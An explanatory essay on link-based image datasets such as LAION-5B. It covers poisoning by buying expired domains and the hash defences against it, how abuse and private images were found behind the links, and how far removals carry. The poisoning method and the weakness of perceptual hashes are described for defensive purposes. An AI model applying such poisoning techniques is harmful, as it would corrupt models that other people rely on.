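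A memorandum by the Institute for National Security Studies, an Israeli think tank, lists "Wikipedia and LAION Attacks (2023)" alongside the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, in its chapter on prominent real-world cases (INSS, 2026). The LAION item is evidently the same study, in which no trainer outside the team received a tampered picture. PromptRiskDB's *Web-Scale Data Poisoning*, an entry copied from a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, more accurately labels the study an exercise.

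Nobody seems to have documented a real case of a person poisoning a link dataset through expired domains. That is only mildly reassuring, because a model developer who has no record of the original files has no good way to detect an attack.

### The hash check

The defence that Carlini and colleagues proposed starts on the day the list-maker collects the pictures. Let x be the file that the list-maker receives from an address, and H a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a 256-bit number. The list-maker publishes

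h = H(x)

in the same row as the address and caption. Later the trainer's program receives a file x′ from that address and keeps it only if

H(x′) = h

Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash, so a substituted image fails the check.

At 32 bytes each, the hashes for LAION-5B take up about 187 gigabytes, less than a quarter of the space that its addresses and captions need. Computing them adds little work, because a list-maker who scores pictures with CLIP has to download every one anyway.

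The team wrote to the makers of all ten datasets. LAION and the makers of Conceptual Captions then published SHA-256 hashes for six lists. LAION-5B already had hashes, but LAION had computed them from the text of the address and caption, so they could be used to detect changes to a row but not to the picture itself. The team also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the download program that made about three quarters of the requests to the team's domains.

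Publishing hashes doesn't ensure that people check them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes at the time of the study, but no official download program. The team examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, and ten of the twelve ignored the hashes. One FaceScrub script checked them by default, and one PubFig script came with a separate checking program that users had to run themselves.

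Trainers who use img2dataset also have to turn the check on, and one reason to leave it off is that it also rejects files that have only been harmlessly resized or compressed. In 2023 it would have discarded 62 percent of the pictures still online in the small version of Conceptual Captions, and nobody had yet seen the attack it guards against.

A matching hash shows only that the picture is the same as when the hash was computed. NCSC-NZ warns that such checks don't reveal changes made before publication. This is a practical concern for LAION-400M because nobody had saved its original files, so its hashes presumably come from a later download. A picture swapped before that download would pass the check.

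The trainer also has to trust that the list is genuine, since somebody who altered a copy of it could alter the hashes too. Carlini's team suggested a public log of rows and hashes, so that anyone could check that their copy matched everyone else's. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of sound classifiers, proposes condensing a dataset into one signed value with a Merkle tree. The software hashes every file, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single number remains. Changing any file changes that number. About 29 hashes would be enough to prove that a file belongs to LAION-400M, which has 408 million pictures, because 29 rounds of pairing can cover 2²⁹, or about 537 million, files.

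If a trainer published such a number before training, the trainer could later prove that a photograph was in the set, and the photographer would not have to rely on weak statistical tests of the finished model. But only someone who holds the full set of hashes can produce the proof, so the photographer would still need the trainer's cooperation or a court order.

### Why a perceptual hash is not enough

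A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when somebody resizes or re-encodes a picture, which is why platforms use it to find copies of known abuse images. COYO-700M includes one for each picture. Checking against it would keep most of the pictures that a cryptographic check rejects, but an attacker can get round it. To recognise altered copies, a perceptual hash has to give many different files the same or nearly the same value. An attacker can look for a harmful picture among those files, and researchers have shown several times that this is possible. Carlini and colleagues therefore concluded that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent the attack.

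Hash checks would still catch most of the substitutions that people have observed. An advertisement, an "image not available" graphic or a photograph of a newer product looks different from the original, and nobody designed it to match the original's hash.

Trainers could also check domain ownership and discard changed pictures only from domains with a new registration date. When Carlini's team looked for attackers among the Conceptual Captions domains with more than ten pictures, it found only three with both a changed picture and a new registration date, which suggests that this rule would discard almost no data. The rule would fail against a hacked website or an original owner who swaps pictures on purpose, but it would stop the cheap version of the attack, in which someone buys an expired domain.

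### Lists published since 2024

Three large web datasets, MMC4, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, came out in 2023, after the study first circulated. Carlini and colleagues checked them for a later version of their paper and found no cryptographic hashes in any. Between 0.09 and 0.24 percent of each dataset's data was on expired domains.

Nobody seems to have repeated this survey for lists published since 2024. LAION's Re-LAION-5B, published that year, includes hashes, which Dominguez-Catena and colleagues compared with the pictures they downloaded. But LAION was one of the organisations Carlini's team had contacted, so its list is weak evidence of what others do. In May 2025 the NSA and its partners were still advising list-makers to attach a hash to every file. Anyone using a newer list has to check its files for hashes.

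### Storing the pictures instead

A list-maker can avoid the problem by storing the pictures and giving every trainer the same copies. *Public Domain 12M* (Meyer, Padgett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company Spawning did this for a collection of 12.4 million pictures. Spawning gathered 38 million addresses from museums, libraries, Wikimedia Commons and iNaturalist, a site for photographs of plants and animals. It took only pictures that the source had marked as public domain or CC0, a declaration that the owner gives up all rights. It spread the downloads over two months to reduce the load on the websites, then selected about the best third for the collection.

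Anyone can search the collection and flag a picture for any reason, including privacy. A flagged picture is hidden immediately. After a review, Spawning either restores it or replaces it with one of about 25 million spare pictures that is similar in content, size and visual quality. A public log for each picture records the changes. Every trainer therefore gets the same replacement, whereas trainers who fill the gaps in a link dataset on their own may use different ones.

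All this costs money, and much of it came from sponsors. An Amazon programme for public datasets hosts the files, and Google donated computing time. Writing new captions for about 29 million pictures took eight high-end processors about 18 days. Spawning also needs people to review the flags for as long as the collection is in use. But Meyer and colleagues point out that a link dataset has hosting costs too, which fall on the source sites. Every new trainer downloads the pictures again from these sites, many of which are public institutions.

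Storing copies doesn't help if a picture was already bad when it was collected. Carlini's team demonstrated this problem with Wikipedia, which publishes a full copy of its text twice a month. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but an edit made just before the copying stays in that copy. The team estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5 percent of English articles, leaving aside Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing. One remedy is to wait before downloading. Meyer and colleagues left two weeks between listing the pictures on Wikimedia Commons and downloading them, so that volunteers had time to remove bad uploads.

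The collection is also small: LAION-5B has more than 400 times as many rows. Public-domain pictures lean towards Western countries and earlier decades, so a model trained on them will have had few examples of modern things. The collection's captions came from a model trained on copyrighted material.

Nobody could build a stored version of LAION-5B in the same way. Meyer and colleagues write that they can archive their pictures only because they understand them to be in the public domain. Storing LAION-5B's pictures would bring back the copyright problem that publishing links is meant to avoid. LAION would also be storing and distributing any illegal pictures itself, and it would keep supplying photographs that people had since taken offline. Even public-domain pictures carry some of these risks. A photograph can be free of copyright and still invade someone's privacy, and Spawning admits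 that it can't guarantee every label is right.

### Who could have stopped it

If the new owner of the umbrella shop's domain replaces the pictures and a company trains a model on them, the new owner is to blame but may be anonymous or in another country. Four other parties could have prevented or detected the substitution.

The shopkeeper could have kept paying for the domain, but probably never knew about the list and had no reason to. If the shopkeeper were held responsible, anyone would have to pay for their domain forever once a stranger linked to their site.

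The list-maker saw the original picture and could have published its hash with almost no extra work. After the collection is over, only someone who kept an early copy can do this. The list-maker can also look for expired domains without downloading any pictures. LAION-400M has 5.6 million domains, and checking them all once takes about three hours at 500 lookups a second, the limit Carlini's team set for itself.

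The NSA and its partners also want list-makers to download the pictures again at intervals, check any that have changed, and remove or flag the affected rows. For LAION-5B, each round would occupy ten machines for a week, at the speed Beaumont reports for img2dataset, and would put a new load on millions of websites. This is a lot to expect of a non-profit that relies on volunteers, though it could reasonably be expected to look up the domains.

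Beaumont has unusual influence because his download tool, img2dataset, handles most of the traffic. A different default in the program would probably change more downloads than any official advice. But the program can't check hashes that a list doesn't contain, and users would soon switch off a default that discarded more than half of an old list. The program could instead show the user how many files fail the check. Beaumont gives it away, and nobody pays him to protect its users.

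The trainer is the last to handle each file and can compare it with its hash, or compare the domain's registration date with the date of the list. The NSA and its partners advise trainers to discard every file that fails a hash check. For web data without hashes, they suggest keeping a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, since an attacker would have to control them all. That would also remove most small shops and personal pages from the data. The NSA and its partners advise organisations that can't check such data properly not to use it for now.

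None of this is binding, but it makes a trainer's later claim of ignorance less plausible. Before 2023 a company could have argued that nobody had pointed out the risk. The study has been public since then, and since May 2025 security agencies in four countries have warned about LAION's and COYO's lists by name. Thompson's test for ignorance asks whether a person should have expected a mistake of this sort, and it now counts against a trainer who checks nothing.

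The trainer is also the only one of the four who can repair the model, by training it again without the substituted pictures. To identify those pictures, the trainer must have kept the files or their hashes. People who receive only the weights can't check the pictures at all. The agencies advise them to ask the developer for an assurance that the training data contained nothing known to be compromised, but a developer who never checked the files could give that assurance truthfully.

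## Finding illegal and private images behind the links

A trainer who checks every file against its published hash gets the same pictures the list-maker saw, including any that were illegal or private from the start. The dataset contains only text and numbers, so an outsider looking for illegal or private pictures has to download the files or work from the captions, scores and other data that the list-maker published.

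Downloading images of child sexual abuse is usually a crime. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023), American law forbids viewing, searching for or possessing them, even by accident, so most American institutions can't check a suspected image themselves. Those allowed to check have official permission. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, downloads and keeps abuse images under an agreement with the Crown Prosecution Service. Two researchers at Purdue University have law enforcement status and work in a secured police facility. Bryce Westlake, an American professor of justice studies, sends some of this work to colleagues in Canada, where the law makes exceptions for research.

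American law also gives companies little reason to start looking for abuse images. Online services must report the ones they become aware of, but they don't have to search for them. Westlake suspects that people who build datasets ignore the problem because they have no solution and would have to act if they drew attention to it.

### How Thiel searched without looking

People had complained about LAION-5B long before anyone measured the problem. In August 2022 a user reported a row to Hugging Face because its caption seemed to describe paedophilia. Seven months later one of the dataset's engineers answered that the link was dead and that LAION had removed the row anyway. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers had been flagging some of the images in online forums since April 2023. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, wrote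 that people had spent a lot of time looking for abuse images and had found none.

David Thiel began his study of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in AI training data in September 2023, after a tip from Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who had found a suspicious Spanish caption. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) combined four techniques. Thiel described how they fitted together in Hendrix's interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023).

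Thiel's main tool was PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that computes a perceptual hash of a picture and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. He sent only each picture's web address, and Microsoft's computers fetched the picture, so no file reached Stanford. The first sample, which came from the tip, produced no matches.

The service accepted five requests a second by default. At that speed, checking all 5.85 billion rows would take 37 years, and checking the 175 million that LAION had tagged as probably sexual would take 13 months. Thiel therefore started with the rows that LAION's program had scored as most likely to be unsafe. Most of the abuse images he eventually found had a score above 90 percent, partly because he looked there first.

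Thiel passed each match to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose analysts are allowed to view such images. They removed false matches and noted cases where they couldn't tell the person's age. Thiel then used the confirmed images as starting points for a similarity search, where a false match would have led to more false matches.

The similarity search used the CLIP vectors that LAION had published with the list, which let Thiel find the rows closest to a confirmed abuse image without opening any of the links. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that in the first portion of the multilingual part of LAION-5B, 27 PhotoDNA matches led to 2,773 similar rows. Of these, 1,954 still returned a picture, and PhotoDNA recognised 88 of those pictures, or 4.5 percent. The 88 showed 43 different images, some of which appeared as many as eight times.

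PhotoDNA recognises only images already in its database. To find others, Thiel used a classifier from Thorn, a child safety organisation, which estimates whether an unfamiliar picture shows abuse. The classifier ran in a temporary cloud environment, and the Canadian analysts checked its top results. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for reports of child abuse images, also gave Thiel the cryptographic hashes of known abuse files, which he compared with the hashes in LAION's data.

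| Technique | What it examines | Works if the link is dead? | What it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | The picture | No | Known images, including resized copies |
| Similarity search | LAION's vectors | Yes, but nobody can then check the result | Rows close to a confirmed image |
| Thorn's classifier | The picture | No | Images that no database contains yet |
| Cryptographic hashes | LAION's file hashes | Yes | Exact copies of known files |

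Thiel's team reported the addresses to NCMEC and the Canadian centre (Stanford Internet Observatory, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*) to get the pictures taken down at the source.

### 3,226 suspected, 1,008 confirmed

According to press reports, Thiel's techniques flagged 3,226 rows as suspected abuse images, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. The other 2,218 could still be abuse images, because an analyst can confirm a picture only if it is still online, and even then the person's age may be unclear. 404 Media also mentions "at least 2,000" suspected entries, without explaining how that relates to the other two figures. All three figures count rows, so an image that appears in eight rows is counted eight times.

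Even the larger total is only about one row in 1.8 million. Thiel still concluded that anyone who had downloaded the files behind LAION-5B in late 2023 had thousands of illegal images, because downloading everything includes the rare items.

Thiel's count is certainly too low, partly because about 30 percent of the addresses he checked no longer worked. If abuse images had disappeared at the same rate as other images, the checks that need a live picture would have found only 70 percent of them, and the true number would be 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43 times what they found. In the sample above, the 819 dead rows would have held about 37 more matches. But abuse images should disappear faster than other images, since police and charities work to remove them. Thiel thought the total might be 30 to 50 percent higher, and his gut feeling was two to five times what he had found, or roughly 6,500 to 16,000 rows.

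Content drift also hides abuse images, because PhotoDNA finds no match if a website has replaced the image with a placeholder. LAION's cryptographic hash could still identify the original, but only if NCMEC had exactly the same file. The databases of known images are also incomplete, and Thiel's first step missed rows that LAION's program had wrongly scored as safe. LAION later matched its list against its partners' databases for Re-LAION-5B and removed 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online*.

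Many of the images came from ordinary websites. MediaPost names Reddit, Twitter, WordPress and Blogspot as well as large pornography sites. Thiel pointed out that platforms usually scan a picture when somebody uploads it. They may miss pictures uploaded before they started scanning, or before the pictures' hashes entered the databases. A source site could find these without a link dataset by rescanning the files on its own servers.

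### What LAION knew

In 2021, before LAION-5B came out, a researcher asked in LAION's public chat group how LAION handled illegal material. Richard Vencu, its lead engineer, answered that distributing a link to an illegal image could probably count as illegal. He wrote that LAION had tried to remove such links, but "there's no guarantee all of them are out". Nothing in the exchange suggests that he knew of specific illegal links.

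LAION's filter used CLIP to compare each picture with a set of unwanted words. Thiel thought some of the words were poorly chosen. "Underaged", for example, is a legal category that a model trained on captions is unlikely to recognise, and people who post abuse images are unlikely to use the word. He also said that LAION could have filtered out every known abuse image during the crawl if it had consulted a child safety organisation.

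LAION was in a better position to screen the images for illegal material than anyone who came later, because its machines downloaded every picture while the links still worked. But they processed about 3,300 to 5,000 addresses a second, hundreds of times more than PhotoDNA accepted by default, so LAION would have needed a special arrangement with Microsoft or with an organisation that holds hashes. It made such an arrangement for Re-LAION-5B, after the scandal. Nobody can say whether the same partners would have helped a little-known group of volunteers in 2021, but LAION doesn't appear to have asked.

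Developers who trained models on these datasets could also have checked the images themselves. Google's developers audited LAION-400M when they built the first version of their image generator, Imagen. They found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, and judged the dataset unfit for public use. Google told 404 Media that it never released that version of Imagen and that later versions used no LAION data.

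Thiel had not contacted LAION before publishing. In response to the study, LAION (2023) temporarily took its datasets offline on 19 December, a day before the study came out. It repeated that they contained only links, and said that it had filtered them rigorously and was working with the Internet Watch Foundation to find illegal content. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that European data protection law required such data to be deleted immediately.

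Hugging Face told 404 Media that it scans user uploads and acts on reports, but that a list of links poses additional challenges. An image scanner cannot find illegal pictures in a table of text, so to check LAION-5B, Hugging Face would have had to follow the links itself.

### Photographs of children

Private photographs are easier to audit than illegal images in one way, because researchers may lawfully look at them. But nobody keeps a database of private pictures to match against, and a family snapshot looks the same whether or not the family wanted strangers to see it.

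Human Rights Watch (2024) found 170 photographs of Brazilian children in LAION-5B after reviewing less than 0.0001 percent of it, or fewer than 5,850 rows. Many of the children were easy to trace from the caption or web address. One picture showed a two-year-old with her newborn sister, and the caption and the data embedded in the file gave both names and the exact location of the hospital. A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported 190 photographs of Australian children. One caption gave the full names and ages of two small boys and the name of their preschool, which did not seem to appear anywhere else online.

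These numbers can't be scaled up to the whole list. If the reviewed rows had been a random sample, the list would hold at least 170 million photographs of Brazilian children, which is not believable. The researchers presumably searched for likely rows, so their findings show that the list contains such photographs and how much some of them reveal, but not how many there are. The later totals in Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024), 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian, count children rather than photographs.

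Some families had taken precautions. One picture came from a YouTube video that its creator had set to "unlisted", which kept it out of YouTube's search results. Other pictures were on blogs or sharing sites where few people would have seen them. Although the pictures were technically public, their obscurity had protected them reasonably well until a crawler collected their addresses.

LAION confirmed the findings and promised to remove the rows. Human Rights Watch later checked Re-LAION-5B and found the reported photographs gone. But LAION also said that children and their guardians were responsible for taking the pictures off the internet, and that removing them was the best protection. Hong and colleagues report that a LAION author had likewise referred a person to the hosting website after they found their own leaked medical records through the dataset.

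Parents who want to follow this advice first have to learn that the picture is in the list. Even if the website then deletes the picture, its caption stays in the list. The text of LAION-5B included the two boys' names, ages and preschool, so every downloaded copy did too.

### Résumés, passports and faces

In April 2025, Hong and colleagues downloaded a random sample of CommonPool to estimate totals for the whole dataset. They used the version with 12.8 million rows, a thousandth of the full list. They extracted text from the images with software, then used Microsoft's Presidio program to flag names, addresses and identity numbers in that text and in the captions. Presidio often mistakes random digits for account numbers, so people inspected the flagged images before counting them.

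They found credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports and birth certificates, some of them children's. They gave no total for these documents, but they did count résumés. A keyword search led to 3,634 downloadable pictures, of which 805 showed legible résumés or cover letters that were not obviously fake. The researchers then searched for the people named and accepted 168 of the documents as real, requiring a LinkedIn profile, news article or similar source to match at least three details, such as a middle name, employer or graduation year.

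Multiplying by a thousand gives 168,000 for all of CommonPool. Allowing for chance in the sampling gives a range of 136,000 to 200,000, and the headline figure, "at least 136,000", is the bottom of that range. The real number is probably higher, since the search missed résumés without the chosen English words and people without a public profile.

Many of the 168 documents gave a phone number and a physical address. Some disclosed a disability, a criminal record, the birth dates of the writer's children or the contact details of referees. Some people had evidently posted their résumés themselves to find work, but 54 of the 168 images came from a Microsoft Bing image server and 53 from Pinterest's. If a job seeker deletes the original, the copy that the dataset links to may remain online.

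CommonPool's download tool can blur only the faces that a detection program found when CommonPool's makers built the list. To test that program, Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random pictures. Rekognition detected faces in 1,445 pictures where the first program had found none. The team checked all of these and found real human faces in 854. The rest were drawings or errors. At that rate, CommonPool's 12.8 billion rows would include about 109 million pictures with unblurred faces, with a range of 100 to 119 million.

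Most of the missed faces were smaller than 400 square pixels, about 20 by 20, and hard to recognise, so this figure is less serious than it sounds. Others were clear, and 48 of the 854 pictures showed children under 13. Blurring also doesn't remove the information that cameras and editing programs store in a file. About 102,000 pictures in the sample had location tags. In a subsample of 5,000, 28.6 percent of the tags gave precise coordinates, and about 6 percent of those pictures also included a person's name. If the subsample is typical, the full list links to about 29 million pictures with exact locations.

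Hong and colleagues had to store other people's documents to find all this. They kept the pictures on a secure server, and they reworded the captions they printed and added false details so that readers could not trace anyone.

### What companies report about their own data

Companies can also scan their closed collections, and several now say they do. The largest disclosure came from Amazon. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg story, Amazon reported to NCMEC hundreds of thousands of suspected abuse images in its training data in 2025, and removed them before training. NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024, and most came from Amazon.

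Outsiders misunderstood these reports for months. Amazon had compared its training data with hashes of known abuse images, and none of its reports concerned an AI-generated picture. But NCMEC's form had a single box marked "Generative AI", which Amazon ticked. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (2026) recounts that the *New York Times* and others took 380,000 Amazon reports from the first half of 2025 as evidence of a surge in AI-generated images.

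It is still unclear from this number how much CSAM the data contained. Amazon set its scanner to flag loose matches, and says that this produced a high percentage of false positives. Nobody has published the actual percentage or the size of the collection. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports didn't include the files, their hashes, or anything about where Amazon had found them. NCMEC therefore couldn't try to get the pictures taken down or help the police find victims. Amazon says that it doesn't have this information because of how it obtained the data. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon says it told NCMEC this when it set up the reporting in 2024.

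Every row of a link dataset includes a web address, which Amazon's reports lacked. Thiel had far fewer findings, but because they came with addresses, they could lead to removals at the source. Amazon may have used link datasets as well, but it hasn't named its sources.

Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg they had found and reported suspected abuse images in training data. Meta said it scans its data but did not say whether it had found any. Anthropic also scans its training data and said it had reported no such images. NCMEC said companies other than Amazon had sent very few reports, but that these were detailed enough for the police to use. In November 2026 OpenAI published a description of its own classifier for abuse images, with guidance on building it into a child safety system.

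Outsiders can't test any of these statements. *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (Tech Times UK, September 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that xAI trained its chatbot Grok on abuse images. The plaintiffs can't search xAI's data as Thiel searched LAION's, so the claim will be hard to prove or refute unless the court orders the company to disclose the data.

### Blaming the list that can be inspected

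Thiel expected people to treat his findings as an argument against open models, and thought this would be a mistake. He could do the study only because LAION had published its list, and he suspected that closed models had the same problem to varying degrees. Human Rights Watch made the same point about its own research. LAION-5B has a documented count of abuse images and most closed datasets have no count, so it would be unfair to conclude that the closed ones are cleaner.

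The counterargument is that publishing such a dataset itself does harm. LAION gave the public thousands of links to abuse images, along with a score for sexual content and vectors for finding similar pictures. Thiel used these tools, and they would have worked equally well for someone who wanted the images. CommonPool has a similar flaw, because the face positions it publishes for blurring also let users extract the faces. Cleaning a public list can make matters worse, because anyone with the old and new versions can compare them to find the deleted links. Thiel first hoped to remove only the bad rows, but came to think that the LAION datasets "just need to be scratched", with perhaps some copies kept for research.

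No one knows how many people have used a link dataset to look for abuse images, and criminals have other sources. The harm to ordinary users is much better established. Everyone who downloaded all the images in LAION-5B got illegal ones, and the dataset had been public for more than 20 months before Thiel published his count.

The argument for openness therefore strongly supports letting outsiders inspect training data, but gives weaker support for releasing a list before anyone has checked it. LAION could have had its pictures matched against the hash databases before publishing. Closed developers could let a child protection organisation run the same check and publish the result, along with the size and sources of the collection. Neither check requires making the links public. Thiel wanted closed training sets to be open to such audits, for other safety problems as well as child abuse.

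Auditing only public lists may make developers more secretive. Hong and colleagues acknowledged that their study could have this effect by making companies fear legal trouble, although they noted that most already disclosed little. By the end of 2023, Thiel thought that newer versions of Stable Diffusion had improved, but said that their makers had also revealed less about how they trained them.

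## What removing an image achieves at each stage

Suppose a choir's website displays a photograph of one of its singers, with her full name in the alt text. In 2021 a list-maker's software recorded the photograph's address and alt text, and a year later a company downloaded the photograph and trained an image generator on it. The singer has since left the choir and wants the photograph gone. The table shows what removing it at each of five points would do on its own.

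| Removal | Who can do it | What stops | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the file from the choir's website | The choir, or the company that runs its server | All later downloads from that address, whichever list the trainer uses | Her name in every list, copies on other websites, files that trainers already have, trained models |
| Deleting the row from the list | The list-maker | Downloads by people who use the new version | The photograph itself, old versions of the list, derived datasets, other lists |
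| Deleting the platform's copy of the list | The platform, or the list-maker who uploaded it | New downloads of the list from that platform | Copies of the list elsewhere, and the photograph itself |
| Deleting the trainer's copy of the photograph | The trainer | Its use in that trainer's next model | The model already trained, and other trainers' copies |
| Removing its influence from the model | The trainer, by retraining; others with the weights can attempt it | Its influence on the new version, if the trainer retrains | Copies of the old weights, and models that others built on them |

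### Deleting the file

Only the first removal, in which the choir deletes the file, affects trainers unknown to both the singer and the list-maker. Anyone who then requests that address gets an error, even if they are working from a ten-year-old copy of the list, so nobody has to find these trainers or persuade them to cooperate. This is the best argument for publishing links. If the list-maker had distributed the pictures instead, every copy of the dataset would still contain the singer's.

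*BabelFake* (2026), a collection of recordings for deepfake research, shows how much work it takes to get a similar result with stored files. Its makers plan to give it only to verified academic researchers who sign an agreement, and to record who has a copy. If a participant withdraws, the makers will delete the original recordings and every derived sample with that person's face or voice. Because they can't recall copies they have already distributed, they will also notify all recipients, who must delete the same material. Unlike deleting a file at its source, this reaches people who downloaded the data earlier, but it needs a register of recipients, which public link datasets don't have. Hong and colleagues report that Hugging Face had counted 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets, which include CommonPool, with half a million in October 2024 alone. Many may be repeat downloads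 by the same users, but nobody could notify every user.

Social media researchers have also moved from sharing content to sharing references to it. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) compares a Twitter collection from 2009 and 2010, which openly included the full text of posts and users' locations, with the newer GeoCoV19Tweets, which contains only post identification numbers. Researchers have to request the text of each post from X (formerly Twitter), which no longer supplies posts that users have deleted.

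A dataset of links protects people less after a deletion than a list of post numbers does. The number of a deleted post reveals almost nothing, but the singer's row still contains her name. Posts on X also come mainly from X itself, whereas copies of a photograph can be on many servers. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicate images in LAION-5B, about 12 percent of its rows. If a local newspaper copied the choir's photograph, that copy stays online after the choir deletes its own, and it may have a separate row in the dataset.

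The choir may want to keep the photograph on its site and only refuse AI crawlers. Whether a refusal made today affects downloads from an old list depends on the download program. The program that comes with *RefinedGAW* checks each website's current robots.txt file before downloading, because many of the archived pages date from before site owners could state such refusals. CommonPool uses web snapshots from 2014 to 2022, which are also mostly older than the refusals. A developer of its download program said that the program ignores current robots.txt files for practical reasons, although it respects tags on individual images. If the choir changes only its robots.txt file, it would therefore stop downloads through the *RefinedGAW* program but not through CommonPool's.

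Deletion that carries through to later users prevents scientists from repeating experiments on the deleted documents. *RefinedGAW* keeps the archived text and may give named researchers temporary access to it, only for non-commercial replication studies. A document that its owner has deleted would then remain available to a few people under supervision.

### Asking LAION to delete a row

If the choir has dissolved or doesn't answer, the singer can ask LAION, which made the list, through its form for requests under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. LAION doesn't consider a name in the alt text personal data if the picture shows somebody else. If the picture shows the person asking, LAION investigates and, if it can verify the request, deletes the row from the data it controls and from future releases. It says it can't do anything about past releases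 that circulate as torrents, which users copy directly from one another's computers.

The singer's request should succeed, since the row has both her face and her name. LAION's rule seems to have been narrower in the past. *The Decoder's Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample* describes how the artist Lapine found a clinical photograph of her face in LAION's data in September 2022. Her doctor, who died in 2018, had taken it in 2013, and she had consented only to the doctor's use of it. The Decoder thought a request would probably fail, because LAION then acted only if the image was linked to details such as a name, phone number or address, even if the person's friends would recognise the face.

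LAION offers no such form to the choir's photographer. It refuses copyright requests on the ground that EU and German law allow research organisations to use protected works for text and data mining. PetaPixel's *AI Image Dataset Demands Money from Photographer Who Requested Removal* (2023) reports that when the German stock photographer Robert Kneschke asked LAION to remove his pictures, its lawyers replied that LAION only kept a database of links, and he then received an invoice for about $1,000.

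There is little public evidence of how well the form works. In *Legal issue(s)* (2023), a complaint on the dataset's Hugging Face page, a user called alexjc wrote that LAION had not processed a single removal request in the copies stored there in more than a year. The user also pointed out that the platform keeps earlier versions of a dataset, so a deleted row would remain in the history. A Hugging Face employee thanked alexjc and said the company appeared to be meeting its obligations, but nobody who identified themselves as speaking for LAION answered the points. A maintainer closed the discussion and later locked it. This is one person's account, and LAION may have handled other requests privately. The point about old versions is easier to check, and it applies wherever a dataset's history is kept. To remove a row completely, the owner has to erase the history as well.

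Hugging Face also links CommonPool's page to a tool by Spawning that lets people search for their own data and have it removed. Hong and colleagues don't consider such tools meaningful consent, because people must first discover that they are in the dataset and then do the work of removing their data.

### Why a deleted row can return

LAION's software found the singer's photograph through a Common Crawl snapshot, which still contains the code of the choir's page. Anyone compiling another list can search the same snapshot, and if the photograph is still online, their software will download it, score it and add the same row to the new list. The photograph can therefore be listed again after LAION deletes its row, unless the choir also deletes the file.

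The choir could ask Common Crawl to remove its page from the archive. Common Crawl agreed to remove articles from the *New York Times* and from publishers represented by the Danish Rights Alliance, but in November 2025 *The Atlantic* reported that the articles were still in the archive. Its reporter, Alex Reisner, also checked when the archive's content files were last modified, and PPC Land reports that none appeared to have changed since 2016.

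In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025), who directs Common Crawl, replied on its behalf that nobody can edit the archive's files after publication without breaking their integrity. Common Crawl instead leaves the addresses out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. A publisher that looks up its own site may therefore find no entries while its articles remain in files that anyone can download. Skrenta denied that this was deceptive and called it standard practice for large web archives. But keeping the files unchanged is a choice, because Common Crawl could replace them with new ones, although doing so at this scale would be expensive and would break references to them.

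*US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Digital Content Next, a trade body for American publishers, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. The trade body alleges that Common Crawl sometimes confirmed it was complying with removal instructions, then said much later that the cost of solving technical problems had prevented it from doing so. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter.

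The singer is in a better position than these publishers because the archive keeps the text of their articles but only the address and alt text of her photograph. Once the choir deletes the file, someone compiling a list of links may find the address but can't download the photograph from it.

### The eight months of Re-LAION-5B

In one large removal of this kind, LAION took LAION-5B offline on 19 December 2023, after Thiel's study, and released Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024. LAION complains that Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months, but that it learned of the study from journalists a day before publication. An earlier private warning would have let LAION withdraw the list before the public knew what was in it, but copies people had already downloaded would have remained.

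LAION couldn't lawfully look at the suspected pictures, and it didn't need to. In early 2023, after the study by Carlini and colleagues, LAION had computed hashes of the files behind its links. It now compared those hashes with lists of hashes from child protection organisations and from Thiel:

| Supplier | Hashes supplied | Matching rows in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
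| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches add up to 2,861, but LAION reports a total of 2,236, so the lists evidently overlapped by at least 600 rows. Since Thiel had confirmed 1,008 live links, LAION thinks the other 1,228 were very probably dead.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links known to its partners, which is reasonable. It also says this figure refutes estimates of many thousands, but that doesn't follow, because the hashes used for matching miss resized copies and uncatalogued images. They also can't identify a picture that disappeared before LAION computed its hash.

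As a precaution, LAION also deleted every row that its program had scored above 0.95 for unsafe content if the text also contained keywords recommended by child protection organisations. This deleted about 65 million rows, or 1.1 percent, and probably removed more of the unknown images than the matching did. For a second version, "research-safe", LAION lowered the threshold to 0.45 to remove most pornography, which deleted about 176 million rows, or 3 percent. It filters its newer derived datasets in the same way.

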